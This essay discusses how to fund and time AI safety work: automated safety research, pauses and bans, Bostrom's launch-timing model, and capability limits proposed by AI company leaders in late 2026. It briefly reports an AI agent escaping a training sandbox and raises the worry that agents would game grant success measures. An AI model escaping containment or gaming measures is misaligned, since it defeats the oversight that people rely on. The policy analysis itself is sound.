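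Someone also has to obtain the compute for automated safety research. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn urges funders to offer very large grants to teams that find a way to use AI labour to improve safety. He thinks monitoring and control are the most obvious candidates, and that conceptual work is the most valuable but the least likely to succeed. One commenter worried that agents would learn to game whatever measure of success a grant used. Hobbhahn accepts that this could happen and says funders should probably stop the programme if it does. Another asked what an outside group could do that a company's own team, with access to the best internal models, couldn't do better.

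Saving money to buy AI labour later is risky because, during an intelligence explosion, AI companies might keep their best models for their own research or raise prices sharply. If the price rose tenfold, a reserve of $1 billion would buy only what $100 million buys now. Funders and governments could reduce this risk by signing advance contracts for compute and access to new models, and companies could commit a share of their own compute to safety. A funder could also pay for tests and checkers now, then release the rest of its money once they reliably catch planted errors.

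## Whether to add effort or to slow AI development

AI tools that speed up safety research can still leave it further behind if they speed up capability research more. In the earlier example, safety researchers had time for only 7.2 months' worth of work before a dangerous system arrived. If companies held capability research to its old pace but let safety researchers keep their AI tools, the same researchers would finish 72 months' worth. Some people conclude that gaining time matters more than adding researchers, and a few think that adding researchers without gaining time is nearly useless.

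### The case for gaining time first

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build superintelligence before its rivals and use its lead to make the system safe. Some critics agreed that superintelligence could be 5 to 15 years away but expected this plan to fail. They said it needed several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that had progressed slowly and on problems that researchers didn't yet understand. A large government project would then have to recognise the right solutions and apply them almost without error.

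These critics wanted an international ban on AI smarter than people. A ban doesn't require anyone to solve alignment, and governments often prohibit far less dangerous things. The critics still wanted some people to work on alignment in case it succeeds, but they didn't want any plan to depend on it. Their point about slow progress is weaker now, because AI agents can correct well-understood faults in small models within two days. But AI has also shortened the time available, and nobody has shown that such methods work on superhuman systems.

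*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown probably wouldn't be enough. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

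The appeal of a ban depends heavily on how dangerous AI is without one. Suppose a campaign for a ban has a one in five chance of success, and failure adds 5 percentage points to the risk because careful developers lose ground to careless ones. If the risk is 90 per cent without a ban and 20 per cent with one, the campaign lowers it by 10 points on average. If the risk is only 5 per cent and a ban would remove all of it, the campaign raises it by 3 points on average.

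### How safety work can speed companies up

Some supporters of a ban think that alignment research has mostly shortened the time left, by making AI more useful and by reassuring people that experts have the danger under control. This could happen even if the research works. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish developers should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. Suppose a company will release a system once the chance of catastrophe falls to 20 per cent, while the public would accept only 2 per cent. At 40 per cent, the company waits. If a new technique halves the risk, the company releases the system, and the public faces a 20 per cent risk now instead of having more years to reduce it. The technique clearly helps only if the company would have released the system anyway, or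 if a regulator holds the company to the public's standard.

Research that exposes danger is less likely to backfire. OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a training sandbox (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is one company's account of its own conduct, but it suggests that evidence of a failure can slow a company down.

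### When a delay backfires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Development may move to less cooperative countries, or into military projects that the rules exempt. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent, so nobody receives the benefits of more advanced AI.

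The advantages and drawbacks of a pause depend on who carries it out. A leading company can pause without a new regulator, and its pause ends naturally when a rival catches up, but no company is more than a few months ahead. A government can impose a longer pause at home, though it may exempt its own military. A strictly enforced global agreement would prevent careless developers from continuing in another country, but it would need powerful inspectors and would be the hardest to end. Aschenbrenner doubts that such an agreement would hold, because a country that broke it might gain a permanent advantage within months.

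Slowing AI development also carries risk if dangerous models are already in use. Gan notes that slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs exposure to each level of capability.

### How long existing people should want to wait

Bostrom's main calculation considers only people alive today and how long they can expect to live. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence that works, they would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for about 1,400 more. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would be better whenever

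(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. Most people also have the option of waiting while safety work makes the launch less dangerous. If the risk falls at a continuous rate r, Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once it drops to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m1 is the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400). If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch at a risk of about 19 per cent. If it removes 50 per cent, they should hold out for about 3 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

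| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People should wait longest when safety progress is slow but not negligible. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

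Some of the short waits come from an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, which gives them 40 more years on average. Yet he also writes that 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. Most deaths come later, when today's population is old, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than in his model. With the real death rate and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk rises from 8 months to roughly ten years. For a 5 per cent risk, the best choice is still to launch at once.

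Bostrom also models a pause between building AGI and deploying it widely. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after AGI is built, because they can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year before AGI arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the next year. In this scenario, the best pause is about nine months.

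If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to build it immediately, then pause for about 16 months before launching it. They would launch four and a half years sooner, with a risk of about 10.5 per cent instead of 9.4.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent under present conditions. A good reason to reject the advice is that it relies on companies stopping once they have AGI, when they would profit most from continuing. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation, and acknowledges that counting them could make even very long delays worthwhile. The paper doesn't endorse any particular policy.

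### Why time and researchers are worth more together

Time reduces the risk only if people use it for safety work, and more people can make better use of it. Suppose 1,000 researchers reduce a 20 per cent risk at a rate of 5 per cent a year, and that three times as many researchers would reduce it three times as fast. The risk that remains when AGI arrives is:

| Researchers | AGI in two years | AGI in four years |
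|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| 3,000 | 14.8% | 11.0% |

Two more years of research remove 1.7 percentage points of risk if there are 1,000 researchers, and 3.8 points if there are 3,000. Tripling the number of researchers removes 3.3 points if they have two years, and 5.4 points if they have four. In this example, extra time and extra researchers make each other more valuable until research has removed about 63 per cent of the risk. After that, too little risk remains for more of one to increase the value of the other.

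Because extra effort brings diminishing returns, adding time helps more than adding people. Cook and Corlouer guess that tripling the effort would speed up progress by only 39 per cent. If so, with two years left, a field of 3,000 people would remove 0.7 points more than a field of 1,000. Two extra years would give the smaller field more than twice that gain.

A delay also gives the field time to grow. If a field of 1,000 researchers grows by 26 per cent a year, it does about 2,500 person-years of work in the first two years and 4,000 in the next two. Recruiting before a delay is certain would make the delay more useful, and the recruits would still do some good if the delay never came.

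Better tests can also increase the value of time. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, repeated safety tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. The tests help because people launch sooner after good results and wait after bad ones, so a company that had already fixed its release date would gain nothing from them.

### The limits that company leaders proposed in late 2026

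Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that companies "must make wise use of the time we gain". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that in November he disclosed a delay in training.

That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, so it is not fixed. It proposes principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people directing the work. Mowshowitz (2026) examines these principles in *On Dario's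 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland mainly objects that the essay contains little about international agreements.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep building smarter AI without giving up human control. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance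 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. During its first stage of training, a model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. The lower the perplexity, the better the model predicts. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computing power, because companies keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing power.

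Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models could therefore be just within the same limit even if one was far better at AI research. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning. A workable rule would also have to include tests of what finished models can do.

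Any limit would also have to cover models that companies do not release. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Although their doubts do not measure the risk, these employees know more about the models than almost anyone outside the companies. Withholding such a model protects customers, but the company could still use it to develop an even more capable successor.

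### Where the next dollar should go

The same example gives a rough way to compare research with campaigning. Suppose the field has 3,000 researchers, AGI is two years away, and a donor has $100 million. At $600,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, the money would pay for about 83 more researchers until AGI arrives. They would lower the risk by about 0.12 percentage points if they were as productive as existing researchers, or by 0.02 points with Cook and Corlouer's diminishing returns.

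A two-year delay would lower it by 3.8 points in the first case and 2.3 in the second. Campaigning for the delay is therefore the better use of the money if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points, or about 1 point with diminishing returns. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what $100 million of campaigning would achieve, and a badly designed delay could do harm.

Someone who expects alignment to fail in the time available should spend most of any additional money on policy work and public advocacy. Policy specialists can draft an agreement and work out how to enforce it, while advocates persuade voters and politicians to support one. The money should also fund some technical work, such as methods for checking that a data centre isn't secretly training a forbidden model. Lifland's view implies similar spending, with particular attention to negotiations with China.

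Altman and Brockman's proposal makes research on monitoring more urgent, since it would determine when companies could pass the first limit. The proposal also creates a need for an independent body to check the companies' claims. Kaplan's criticisms are a reason to spend on measures of capability that companies can't easily game. Amodei's principles require legislation and many more people who can audit AI companies, which would take policy staff and technical training. The doubts that Axios reported make outside access to unreleased models more valuable.

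Bostrom's analysis gives donors a reason to build tests and train safety staff before AGI arrives, so that even a short pause can be used well. Public advocacy is riskier on this view, because a broad movement against AI could make a brief pause permanent. But a company has little reason to pause without outside pressure, and Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign might lead to more funding for safety.

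Donors also differ in what they are free to fund. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund can't use its shares in the company for lobbying or political donations, and AI companies are unlikely to pay for campaigns to limit their own products. Technical researchers therefore have more places to look for money, so a donor without those restrictions or a large stake in AI should give a larger share to policy and advocacy than the field as a whole does.
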